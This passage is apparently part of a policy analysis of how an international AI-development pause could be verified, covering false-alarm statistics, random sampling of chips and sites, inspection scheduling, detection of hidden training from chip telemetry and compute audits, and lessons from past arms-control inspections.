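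Better evidence can lead to more attacks even when there is only one suspect. In another example, a warning sign appears after three-quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 50 per cent sure it was attacked, and in equilibrium the attacker strikes a quarter of the time. Then, after a quarter of attacks, investigators start finding code that proves guilt. Those attacks used to produce only the ambiguous sign, so the sign now appears without the code after just half of attacks. When the defender sees the sign alone, it has more reason to think the alarm is false. It retaliates less often, and the attack rate rises to a third.

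Something similar could happen if AI chips kept logs that sometimes proved a forbidden training run. Inspectors might dismiss suspicious power use too easily when they found no incriminating log. A government that could commit itself to a response would avoid this mistake, because it could keep treating power readings as it did before the logs existed. Baliga and colleagues find that commitment makes every attacker less aggressive, although the defender may do better to commit to retaliating less after an especially ambiguous signal.

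### False alarms across many sites

The false-alarm probabilities so far cover the whole system for the whole pause, but inspectors would check many sites many times. Suppose they check 50 compliant sites every month, and each check independently has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. In a year they make 600 checks. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^600 = 99.8 per cent,

and they should expect about six. To keep the chance of any false alarm over a 36-month pause below 10 per cent, each check could produce one no more than about once in 17,000 times.

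A search for undeclared sites is harder still. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the smaller an AI facility is, the harder it is to tell apart from ordinary buildings and the more buildings could contain it. Suppose one of 10,000 candidate buildings holds a secret cluster, and a survey has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. The survey would flag about 100 innocent buildings, so any given flagged building would have less than a 1 per cent chance of holding the cluster.

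Inspectors would therefore have to check a site again after a first alarm before anyone made an accusation. Suppose the second check is independent and also has a 1 per cent false-alarm probability, and an accusation requires both alarms in the same month. The chance of a false accusation about at least one of the 50 declared sites then drops from 99.8 per cent a year to about 6 per cent. Over 36 months it is about 16 per cent, which is still roughly the level at which the agreement in the example could not begin. Reducing it further would require a third check or a more reliable second one.

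Follow-up checks also miss some violations. If two independent checks each catch 90 per cent of violations, and inspectors accuse a state only when both are positive, they catch only 81 per cent. But if the prior probability of a violation is 5 per cent and each check has a 5 per cent false-alarm probability, requiring both raises the chance that an accused state is guilty from 49 to 94 per cent. O'Neill gives the example of a treaty that lets inspectors drill for radioactivity wherever seismic data suggest a nuclear test. Drilling would almost eliminate false alarms, but inspectors might still miss some explosions.

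Waiting for repeated alarms at the same site works in a similar way, but takes time. If inspectors accused a state only after three monthly alarms at one site within a year, the chance of wrongly accusing the owner of any of the 50 sites would be about 1 per cent a year. A continuing violation with a 50 per cent chance of setting off an alarm each month would almost certainly produce three within a year. The chance of three alarms within six months, however, would be only 66 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for at least one. Late in a pause, when the response window may be shorter than six months, that delay could matter more than the false accusations it prevents.

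These calculations assume that errors are independent, but often they would not be. If every false alarm came from a faulty software update that affected all 50 sites in the same month, the chance of any false alarms in a year would be 11 per cent instead of 99.8 per cent. The expected number per year would still be six, but they would come rarely and 50 at a time, which might look like a nationwide breakout.

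Correlated errors also make follow-up checks less useful. Suppose the second check relies on some of the same power data as the first and repeats half of its false alarms. In the example with the 5 per cent prior, a state that fails both checks would then have a 63 per cent chance of being guilty, instead of 94 per cent, which is too low to justify restarting the race. Similarly, three alarms at one data centre are weak evidence of a violation if an unusual cooling system caused all of them. Inspectors would learn more from visiting the building than from taking a fourth power reading.

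## Dividing inspections among chips, sites and dates

Inspectors cannot check every chip every day, so they have to choose a sample that is large enough to reach the required detection probability and that a cheater cannot plan around.

### How many checks a random sample needs

Suppose a state misuses a share x of its chips. Inspectors draw chips at random, and each check reliably shows whether a chip has done forbidden work. One check misses the violation with probability 1 − x, so the chance that n checks catch it at least once is

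1 − (1 − x)^n.

| Share of chips misused | Checks for 32% detection | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | 39 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 386 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

When the feared violation has a fixed size, the total number of chips affects how many checks inspectors need, even though it does not appear in the formula. A secret programme of 1,000 chips is 1 per cent of a stock of 100,000, and inspectors need 230 checks for a 90 per cent chance of finding it. The same programme is 0.01 per cent of a stock of 10 million, and inspectors need about 23,000 checks for the same chance.

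If a check can miss misuse, x, the share of chips misused, has to be multiplied by the check's reliability. With 1 per cent of chips misused and checks that work 80 per cent of the time, a 32 per cent chance of detection requires 49 checks instead of 39, and a 90 per cent chance requires 287 instead of 230. These figures hold only if the misses are independent. A cheater who has learned to falsify the records on every chip will pass every check. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the cheater can do this, no number of checks can raise the detection probability above 80 per cent.

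More checks also mean more false alarms. If one check in 1,000 wrongly flags a compliant chip, going from 39 checks to 230 raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 4 to 21 per cent.

The cheater must also be unable to predict the draw. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the example of a cheater who tampers with 100 of a computation's 1,000 blocks. Checking 1 per cent of the blocks catches the tampering about 65 per cent of the time, but only if the cheater had to act before learning which blocks would be checked.

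*SciCheck* (2026) tested the formula on forged records of AI training. A verifier re-ran ten randomly chosen segments of each run. When the forger had skipped 10 per cent of the segments, the formula put the pass rate for forgeries at 35 per cent at most, and the actual rate was between 31 and 49 per cent, depending on the type of model. In the worst case, 22 of 45 forgeries passed, 21 of them because the ten draws missed every skipped segment and only one because the check failed on a skipped segment. When the forger had skipped half the segments, no forgeries passed.

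A cheater can also choose where to put the misuse. Suppose a state has 100 data centres of equal size and misuses 1 per cent of its chips. If it spreads the misuse evenly, inspectors who visit 23 sites and check ten chips at each have a 90 per cent chance of finding some. If it instead misuses every chip in one data centre, the same 230 checks have only a 23 per cent chance, because the inspectors must happen to visit that site. Checking one chip at each of the 100 sites would certainly expose the concentrated misuse, and would still have a 63 per cent chance of finding misuse spread evenly. Inspectors should therefore spread their checks across as many sites as they can afford to visit.

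### Sampling AI chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied this arithmetic to large training runs. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model.) In his scheme, software built into each chip records a fingerprint of the model held in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors draw chips from a register, confirm their serial numbers, check for tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner must then provide records of a training run that would have produced each fingerprint. Inspecting one chip that took part in a forbidden run is enough to expose the run.

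Shavit's formula is the one above with an imperfect check. The share x is the number of chips the run needs divided by the number the owner has. A chip's chance of recording at least one fingerprint in a month is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent, which takes the place of the check's reliability. For H100 chips, a run that lasts a year and a 90 per cent chance of detection, the scheme requires this many checks a year:

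| Size of the run (FLOP) | Chips the run needs | Checks if the owner has 100,000 chips | Checks if the owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

A cheater gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more time to sample one of them. Shavit estimates that this improves the chance of evasion by less than 5 per cent. If several owners each lent a few chips to a joint run, no single audit would find much, so inspectors would have to sample the world's chips as a single pool. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take some 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

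The scheme assumes that inspectors know about every chip. Shavit also assumes that a training run can use a chip's full speed. This is cautious, because a cheater who achieved only 40 per cent of that speed would need two and a half times as many chips and would be easier to catch. A fingerprint taken before the run passes the legal limit does not prove a violation, so the guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. Halving the limit in the formula closes this gap but doubles the number of checks. Some chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish such work from AI training. Until someone finds one, owners will need exemptions for some of their chips.

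The number of chips has also grown since 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If all of them matched an H100, Shavit's formula would require about 1.5 million checks a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a year-long run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A 32 per cent chance would require about 260,000 checks a year. At Shavit's rate of work, the higher target would need 1,500 inspectors and the lower one 260.

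Later proposals mostly keep the arithmetic but collect the evidence differently. The earlier scheme needs secure recording software on every chip, and many existing chips lack the hardware for it. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting secure monitoring could take one to two years even if inspectors were already tracking the chips, so their treaty would first gather the chips in monitored sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends several independent sources of evidence, including devices outside the chip and reports from staff, so that one broken security feature would not defeat the whole system. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices on the network cables that capture the data and commit the owner to a record of it, which evaluators examine separately. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes an alternative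 to sampling chips at declared sites, a meter that continuously checks for signs of training.

### Protecting the weakest route

None of these methods works on chips that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them, and that between hundreds of thousands and millions had no known owner. A state could evade even perfect sampling of its declared data centres by training AI in an undeclared one.

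Since a cheater will look for the weakest route, an inspectorate has to consider every route when it divides its effort. Suppose it has 100 teams to divide between declared data centres and a search for undeclared ones. The declared sites are easier to check, so each team there does five times as much to expose a violation. (In these made-up figures, the chance of missing a violation is exp(−0.05 × teams) at declared sites and exp(−0.01 × teams) at undeclared ones.)

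| Teams at declared sites | Teams searching for undeclared sites | Detection at declared sites | Detection at undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 99% | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 17 | 83 | 57% | 56% |

An inspectorate that sent its teams wherever they found the most would choose the top row, and a cheater would respond by building a secret site. The bottom row is best, even though it puts five-sixths of the teams on the search that finds less per team, because it leaves the cheater no better route to switch to.

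Inspectors should aim for equal detection probabilities only if both routes are equally attractive to the cheater. A secret site is less attractive because its owner has to hide the construction, the power supply and the chips. In Gan's example, suppose this burden lowers the cheater's payoff by 0.3, whether or not inspectors find the site. A successful breakout at a secret site is then worth 2.9 instead of 3.2, a failed one is worth 0.7 instead of 1.0, and a detection probability of 18 per cent is enough to deter the attempt. The inspectorate would need about 28 teams to deter cheating by both routes, instead of the 46 needed to reach 32 per cent on each. If secrecy lowered the payoff by more than 0.7, nobody would want to build a secret site, and inspectors would not need to search for one. Measures that make hiding more burdensome can therefore replace inspections.

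Existing proposals lean towards the top row. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight of them and listed 15 kinds of measure for controlling monitored sites, 11 for keeping track of new chips and 8 for finding hidden ones. The number of measures is a rough guide to effort, but they also expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

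Searching for underwater data centers would add little to deterrence while a cheater could use a warehouse instead. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 H100s under the sea, where they would be hard to detect once in place. But such a site would be difficult to build and maintain, and the ships involved might give it away. A mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still to set up.

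The best division of effort also changes over time. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a cheater can only use chips hidden before the agreement began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that secretly building a whole chip supply chain would be very difficult, so factories are a good place to monitor. The inspectorate could then use most of its search teams in the first months to look for hidden chips, and move them to other tasks once they had accounted for the chips made before the agreement.

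### Dividing effort among states

An international inspectorate would also have to divide its budget among the states it inspects. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, studied this problem with the IAEA in mind. They concluded that the inspectorate should spread its effort over the states if extra effort brings diminishing returns, but concentrate on one state, chosen at random, if it brings increasing returns.

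Two invented cases show why:

| | Detection with half the budget | Detection with the whole budget | If the inspectorate splits the budget | If it tosses a coin and spends everything on one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 40% | 60% | 40% for each state | 30% for each state |
| Increasing returns | 15% | 70% | 15% for each state | 35% for each state |

With a threshold of 32 per cent, only the even split deters both states in the top row, and only the coin toss deters both in the bottom row. Random checks of declared chips have diminishing returns, because each extra check is more likely to find something that another check would have found. A search for hidden sites might have increasing returns at first, if a handful of analysts could find nothing until they had enough satellite images, shipping records and informants to compare.

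The coin toss works only if neither state learns the result in time to use it, since the state that was not being checked could then cheat freely. It therefore suits the analysis of satellite images better than visits, which the inspected state can see. The two governments might also find it hard to accept a system that always left one of them unchecked.

There is little research on inspecting several parties. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, knew of very few models of it. Their own model has diminishing returns and assumes, rather than derives, that the inspector spreads its effort evenly over a large population. Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, look for a formal rule for dividing effort among the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the treaty's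 original conception stressed objectivity. A state that receives more visits than its rival may resent them less if they follow from a published formula than from an inspector's hunch.

### A few inspections over many dates

Inspectors also have to decide when to go. In Dresher's game, they have fewer visits than dates and catch a violation only if they come on the date it takes place. If they use up their visits early, the state knows that none are left and can cheat safely afterwards.

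von Stengel solves a general version of this game by working backwards from the last date. Take two dates, one inspection and the payoffs of the pause, so that compared with complying throughout, a cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. The cheater's result depends on what each side does on the first date:

| | The state cheats on date 1 | The state waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors come on date 1 | −1.5 | 0.7 (it cheats safely on date 2) |
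| Inspectors save the visit | 0.7 | 0 (it complies, because they will come on date 2) |

Let a be the chance that inspectors come on date 1. They want the state to gain no more from one choice than from the other, so

−1.5a + 0.7(1 − a) = 0.7a,

which gives a = 0.7 / 2.9, or 24 per cent. They should save the visit the other 76 per cent of the time, because an unused inspection keeps deterring. If being caught cost the cheater only as much as success would bring, they should come on date 1 a third of the time, or a quarter of the time if there were three dates. If being caught cost nothing beyond the lost opportunity, all dates would be equally good.

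The state might also plan several violations, such as a series of small training runs that together produce a strong model. Von Stengel's own example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the last theft completes a bomb. The best inspection schedule does not depend on how many violations have succeeded, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to what the cheater stood to gain from it. Inspectors can therefore follow the schedule without knowing how many violations they have missed.

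However, a serious weakness of a fixed number of visible visits is that they can run out early, even if the inspectors commit to the best schedule and the state complies while visits remain. This happens 24 per cent of the time with one visit for two dates, and von Stengel's formula gives 14 per cent for 12 visits over a 36-month pause.

A separate random draw each month avoids this. If the chance of an inspection is just over 32 per cent each month, regardless of earlier visits, no month is safe for cheating. Inspectors would make slightly fewer than 12 visits on average, but they would need money and staff for more, because there is about a 2 per cent chance that they would have to make 18 or more. A treaty that fixed the probability of a visit would therefore deter cheating better than one that fixed a similar number of visits.

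Dresher's assumptions suit brief violations, such as one forbidden experiment. A breakout that lasts for months gives inspectors several chances to detect it, and if chips store fingerprints, an inspection in June can reveal what a chip's owner did with it in March.

### Findings that arrive too late

Evidence of cheating may be useless if it arrives after the cheater has overtaken its rival. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is therefore 32 per cent in one audit and 69 per cent over three. A regulator who can still impose a fine in the third year may count all three audits. In a pause with a 12-month response window, only the first audit comes in time, so the relevant chance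 of detection is 32 per cent.

Shavit's figures need the same correction. The table gives the number of checks needed to catch a year-long run by about the time it ends. At that rate, inspectors have about a 17 per cent chance of catching it in any one month. By month 24 of the pause in Gan's example, when the window has shrunk to 5.7 months, they would catch about 67 per cent of such runs in time, rather than 90 per cent. Shavit suggests sampling continuously and setting the limit in the formula at a fraction of the real limit, so that inspectors can catch a run before it finishes. Setting it at a quarter of the real limit would require four times as many checks.

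For the same reason, inspectors should spread their checks at random over the year. If they check 230 chips on the same day every year, a cheater who starts the day after has almost 12 months before the next check, which is far too long when the window is 5.7 months. If the 230 checks are spread out, about 110 fall within any 5.7-month period. When 1 per cent of the chips are misused, those 110 checks have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

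An inspection plan should therefore specify how many checks fall within one response window. To have a 32 per cent chance of catching misuse of 1 per cent of the chips, inspectors need 39 checks per window. That means 3.3 checks a month at the start of the pause, rising to 6.8 by month 24 as the window shortens. Analysing a chip's records and agreeing on a finding also take up part of the window. If they take two months, inspectors need 3.9 checks a month at the start and more than 10 by month 24.

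## The accuracy AI verification can reach and the access it needs

Inspectors can only plan a sample if they know how well each check works. In Gan's illustrative example, monitors must find at least 32 per cent of breakouts in time to deter them, and the agreement cannot start if a compliant country's risk of a wrongful finding exceeds about 16 per cent over the pause. A government that wants assurance would need monitors to find 95 per cent of breakouts. Some laboratory tests of AI verification have produced better figures than these, but they measure how often a detector recognises half a minute of computing, not how often inspectors would find a secret programme.

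### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it shows | Why it misses violations | Why it raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Who owns the chips and where they are | Smuggled chips, or use from another country | Lost records, resales, broken chips |
| Satellite and power data | Large buildings, cooling and electricity use | Small sites, or sites inside other industry | Ordinary data centres and factories |
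| On-site inspection | Chips, serial numbers and cables | Closed rooms | Unfamiliar but legal equipment |
| Workload records | What the owner says each chip did | False or missing entries | Mistakes and unclear categories |
| Hardware attestation | Signed reports from a chip about its own work | Tampered hardware | Faulty chips or software |
| Re-running samples | Whether a recorded computation gives the recorded result | Work left out of the record | Small numerical differences |
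| Interviews and intelligence | Plans and hidden sites | Loyal or frightened staff | Rumours, grudges and wrong assumptions |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by the access they need. Some need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, while others work only with its approval. Most proposals begin with computing power because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues, it is measurable and only a few companies have much of it.

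Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which 22 per cent of frontier chips had no known owner. This is the closest figure to an error rate for chip accounting, but it is not a miss rate for inspectors because they would have legal powers that the researchers lacked. Plan A's figure of 98.5 per cent is a target.

Even a complete register would not show who was using the chips. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The company used them for finance and science. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, that many could repeat the DeepSeek-R1 training run in about 50 days. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese model Kimi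 K3 was trained on Blackwell chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. A register would omit any smuggled chips, and it could correctly list rented chips in Thailand while a customer in Beijing used them for forbidden work.

Inspectors would therefore need customer records as well. American cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share that information with the government, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Pooling information across providers matters because a customer could split a training run among several of them. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, judge that providers could probably detect this, but each provider would first have to recognise training on its own chips. Suppose five providers each host a fifth of a run, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance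 of recognising its share. All five will recognise their shares 59 per cent of the time, and at least four will 92 per cent of the time. If they don't share what they find, none of them will see a run above the limit.

For undeclared sites, the 10-megawatt estimate for satellites gives a size limit but not the number of innocent buildings analysts would flag. An inspectorate could measure the rates of both missed data centres and false alarms by giving analysts images of known data centres mixed with ordinary warehouses and factories, and counting their mistakes.

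On a visit, inspectors can check how the chips are connected. Large training runs need fast, sustained communication among many chips, while inference (running a finished model) needs much less, so a treaty could limit the speed of the connections. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tests this idea with compliant, non-compliant and adversarial users in fairly realistic conditions. The main concern it raises is that better algorithms could let people train large models over slow connections, so checks against a limit that works in the first year of a pause might miss violations by the third.

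Insiders can reveal violations that none of these methods would detect. After the Gulf War, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that outsiders discovered them only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. But nobody can estimate the probability that a defection like this will expose a violation. By 2002 Iraq had no such weapons, yet American intelligence agencies still concluded that it was pursuing them, largely because they expected Iraq to hide the evidence.

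Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk company Gladstone AI, says in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist today. This is an expert's judgement about the whole system, while existing measurements cover only single components.

### Detecting training from a chip's own sensors

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's built-in sensors can reveal that it is training a model. They recorded nine readings every second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the data moving in and out. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, about 117 chip-hours, and built a classifier to tell training from inference and other work, such as rendering video.

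Judging 30 seconds at a time, the classifier recognised 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. The distinction has a physical basis, because a chip does about three times as much computation when a model learns from a piece of text as when the model only reads it. Learning therefore uses about three times the energy, which a cheater can spread out but not avoid using.

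Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training runs and improving the classifier to catch them. It learned to recognise every disguise it had seen. To test it on new ones, they left each type of disguise out of its training data in turn and measured how often it detected that type. It detected 95.2 per cent on average, or 92.2 per cent when they included disguises designed by someone who knew how an earlier classifier worked. Those were the hardest to detect, with rates between 43 and 87 per cent. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6 per cent or more, because the chips have to communicate.

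Even 43 per cent is above the 32 per cent in Gan's example, but the two numbers measure different things. A day contains 2,880 half-minute periods, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent the classifier would flag a chip that did no secret training about 88 times a day. If 1 per cent of the periods in a data centre involved secret training, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct, so no inspectorate could treat each flag as a finding.

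A verifier could instead count how often the classifier flags each chip as training. If it flags a chip doing permitted work 3 per cent of the time and a chip running well-disguised training 43 per cent of the time, a day's readings will easily separate them, provided the errors are random. But the errors may not be random. If one customer's permitted software always resembles training, the classifier will flag it all day, and more readings won't help. Inspectors would then need to know what share of permitted programs resemble training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 40 kinds of inference and fewer than 20 kinds of other work, far fewer than a large cloud provider's customers run.

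They also used at most eight chips at once, while a breakout might use thousands. The extra communication between chips should make a large run easier to detect. But the same two people designed both the disguises and the classifier, and a government with a large budget might think of disguises that they did not.

The results also depend on genuine readings, and a government that owns the chips could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevents it. Rahman and Tajdari say inspectors would need sensor readings that the owner cannot alter, a signed channel to carry them to the inspectors, and protection for the monitoring software. This is a form of hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign reports about its own state. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether anyone can build hardware that meets these conditions. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for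 AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to attack a verification system on 16 H100s and publish its failures. Such a test could supply the missing error rate for the hardware.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can rerun a recorded computation and compare the results. The SciCheck experiment found that the comparison rarely failed, but it could not test for work that an owner leaves out of the record.

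Honest results may differ slightly because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. A check that requires an exact match will then flag honest owners, and one that allows too much difference will miss cheating. This problem may be shrinking. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a proposal for monitoring data centres, reports that the inference code for DeepSeek V4 gives identical results however the chips group users' requests. Another commenter accepted this for inference.

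If some answers still differ when inspectors re-run them, the room this leaves for cheating depends on what the quoted error rate counts. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* has drawn a dispute over what a 1 per cent error rate for existing prototypes means. If it meant that 1 per cent of a model's answers never match when re-run, an owner could pass off forbidden work as that 1 per cent. A commenter objects that the figure applies to tokens, the word fragments that make up an answer, which would leave much less room to cheat. An honest answer of 1,000 tokens would then contain about ten mismatches. If an undeclared model disagreed on a fifth of the tokens, its answer would contain about 200, and inspectors could easily tell the two apart.

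### Auditing how companies use their chips

A system that detects only training would miss much of AI research, because researchers also use finished models to write code, generate data and practise tasks. To check compliance with an agreement that restricts research, verifiers need to know what each computation is for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system of records for this.

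Each company would log all its computing, in chip-hours, along with who ran each job, when, on which model and with what data. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs. Any work that makes AI more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. About every two weeks, the company would publish its totals, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities research, and an outside auditor would check the report. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of a company's computing without an agreement and 20 per cent with one.

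The 30 descriptions could be a strong check if auditors can recognise disguised capabilities research. The random choice favours projects that use more computing, so if disguised work made up 10 per cent of the computing used for supposedly harmless research, the chance of drawing at least some of it would be 96 per cent. But if auditors recognised it only one time in five, the chance of catching any would fall to 45 per cent.

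Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define and has many borderline cases, which could produce both kinds of error. They also worry about executives who lie, staff who conspire without their leaders' knowledge and companies that use chips outside the records. Some customers' contracts stop the company from keeping transcripts of their work, so an auditor cannot read them later. In the example without an agreement, 7 per cent of the chips are idle, and auditors would have to confirm that they are.

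They argue that this basic system would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. No audit has measured this error. The proposed system relies on company law and outside auditors. The AI Futures Project, which has a related proposal for limiting how companies use their chips, wants domestic agreements to become international ones if possible. An auditor sent by a rival government would get less help and face more skilled deception.

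### Turning a measurement error into a detection probability

A 6 per cent error describes how far a measurement may be from the truth. It does not mean that auditors catch 94 per cent of violations, because the chance of detection also depends on how large the violation is and how much evidence justifies an accusation.

Suppose that a company may spend 20 per cent of its computing on capabilities research, and that the auditor's estimate varies around the true share in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The auditor accuses the company if the estimate exceeds 32 per cent. The chance of an accusation is

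Φ((true share − 32) / 6),

where Φ is the standard formula for the area under a bell curve. This gives:

| True share of computing spent on capabilities research | Chance that one report leads to an accusation |
|---|---|
| 20% (the company is complying) | 2.3% |
| 26% | 16% |
| 32% | 50% |
| 38% | 84% |
| 44% | 98% |

The same error can therefore give a detection probability from 16 to 98 per cent. Lowering the accusation threshold to 26 per cent would catch half the companies whose true share was 26 per cent, but would raise the probability of a false alarm to 16 per cent per report.

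A company reporting every two weeks would file 78 reports in a 36-month pause. With the threshold at 32 per cent and independent errors, an honest company would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one wrongful accusation. If the auditor averaged a year's reports instead of judging each one separately, the typical error would fall from 6 percentage points to about 1.2. A threshold of 23 per cent would then catch a company at 26 per cent almost every time, and an honest company would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrongly accused each year. But averaging reduces only random errors. If a company misclassifies the same project in every report, as a deliberate cheater would, the year's average is as wrong as a single report.

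Dean and Larsen's wording fits a different reading better, in which 6 per cent is the most that a determined cheater could hide. The detection probability is then close to zero below that level and high above it, and the question becomes how much harm the hidden part could do. Gan's assumption that research speeds up with the square root of computing power gives a rough answer, if the 6 per cent refers to all of a company's computing:

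| Agreement | Speed of research if the company complies | Speed if it hides another 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown to 20% of computing | 55% of normal | 63% of normal |
| Complete halt | 0 | 30% of normal |

Under a slowdown, the cheater gains a little. Under a halt, it makes about 11 months of normal progress in 36 months, more than the leader's entire six-month advantage in Gan's example. An audit that is good enough for a slowdown may therefore be too weak for a halt. (A halt might be easier to audit, because inspectors could treat any training as suspicious.)

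The chance of detecting a violation also depends on the accuracy of every other part of the system. Suppose monitors watch 80 per cent of the chips a cheater might use, the readings have an 80 per cent chance of being genuine, the classifier catches 95 per cent of violations, and officials agree on a finding within the response window 70 per cent of the time. Multiplying these made-up figures gives a detection probability of 43 per cent. A perfect classifier would raise it only to 45 per cent, while watching 95 per cent of the chips would raise it to 51 per cent. If the cheater knows which chips are unwatched and uses only those, the probability is zero.

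### When inspections reveal too much

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) observes that whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on how well states can check each other's compliance. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections even though they want an agreement because the information that proves compliance may also help a rival win a war or an arms race.

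In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ, which is higher if the arming state lets inspectors in. Success also becomes known at once. A cheater who is exposed loses its reward for complying, which can be worth at most S, the amount that both sides together save by not arming. Ignoring the short delay between periods, a deal can deter cheating if

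[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k,

where G is how much better off a cheater is after successful arming than after punishment. With invented values of S = 3, G = 10 and k = 0.2, a 10 per cent chance of success requires monitors to detect 19 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, they must detect 50 per cent. A state that can arm quickly therefore has to accept much closer monitoring.

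Coe and Vaynman call the minimum access needed for assurance the transparency requirement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, states could always meet this requirement by allowing more inspections, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. But inspectors who visit a military base may also learn how to attack it. The security requirement is the most access a state can allow before the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. No deal is possible if assurance requires more access than this.

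In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors can miss violations but never accuse a state that is complying. False alarms would reduce the reward for complying and so raise the minimum accuracy required. Coe and Vaynman also treat the cost of inspections as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, whereas in Gan's example the cost of inspections ends the agreement.

### The test against history

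Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship for years. They never limited armies or air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civil to military aircraft, so France insisted on inspections, and Britain refused them partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

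In Iraq, the sites that inspectors most needed to see included Saddam's palaces and the offices of the agency that hid his weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, although he had none.

The United States and the Soviet Union solved this problem during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators later agreed on narrower access. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides accepted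 the risk and signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

The three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but they include only a handful of negotiations. The model also explains only how dangerous leaders believed inspections to be. In the 1980s Soviet leaders came to think that their generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A state that turns away AI inspectors might be protecting real secrets, overestimating the danger or cheating, and its refusal alone would not show which.

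### Model weights, algorithms and military work

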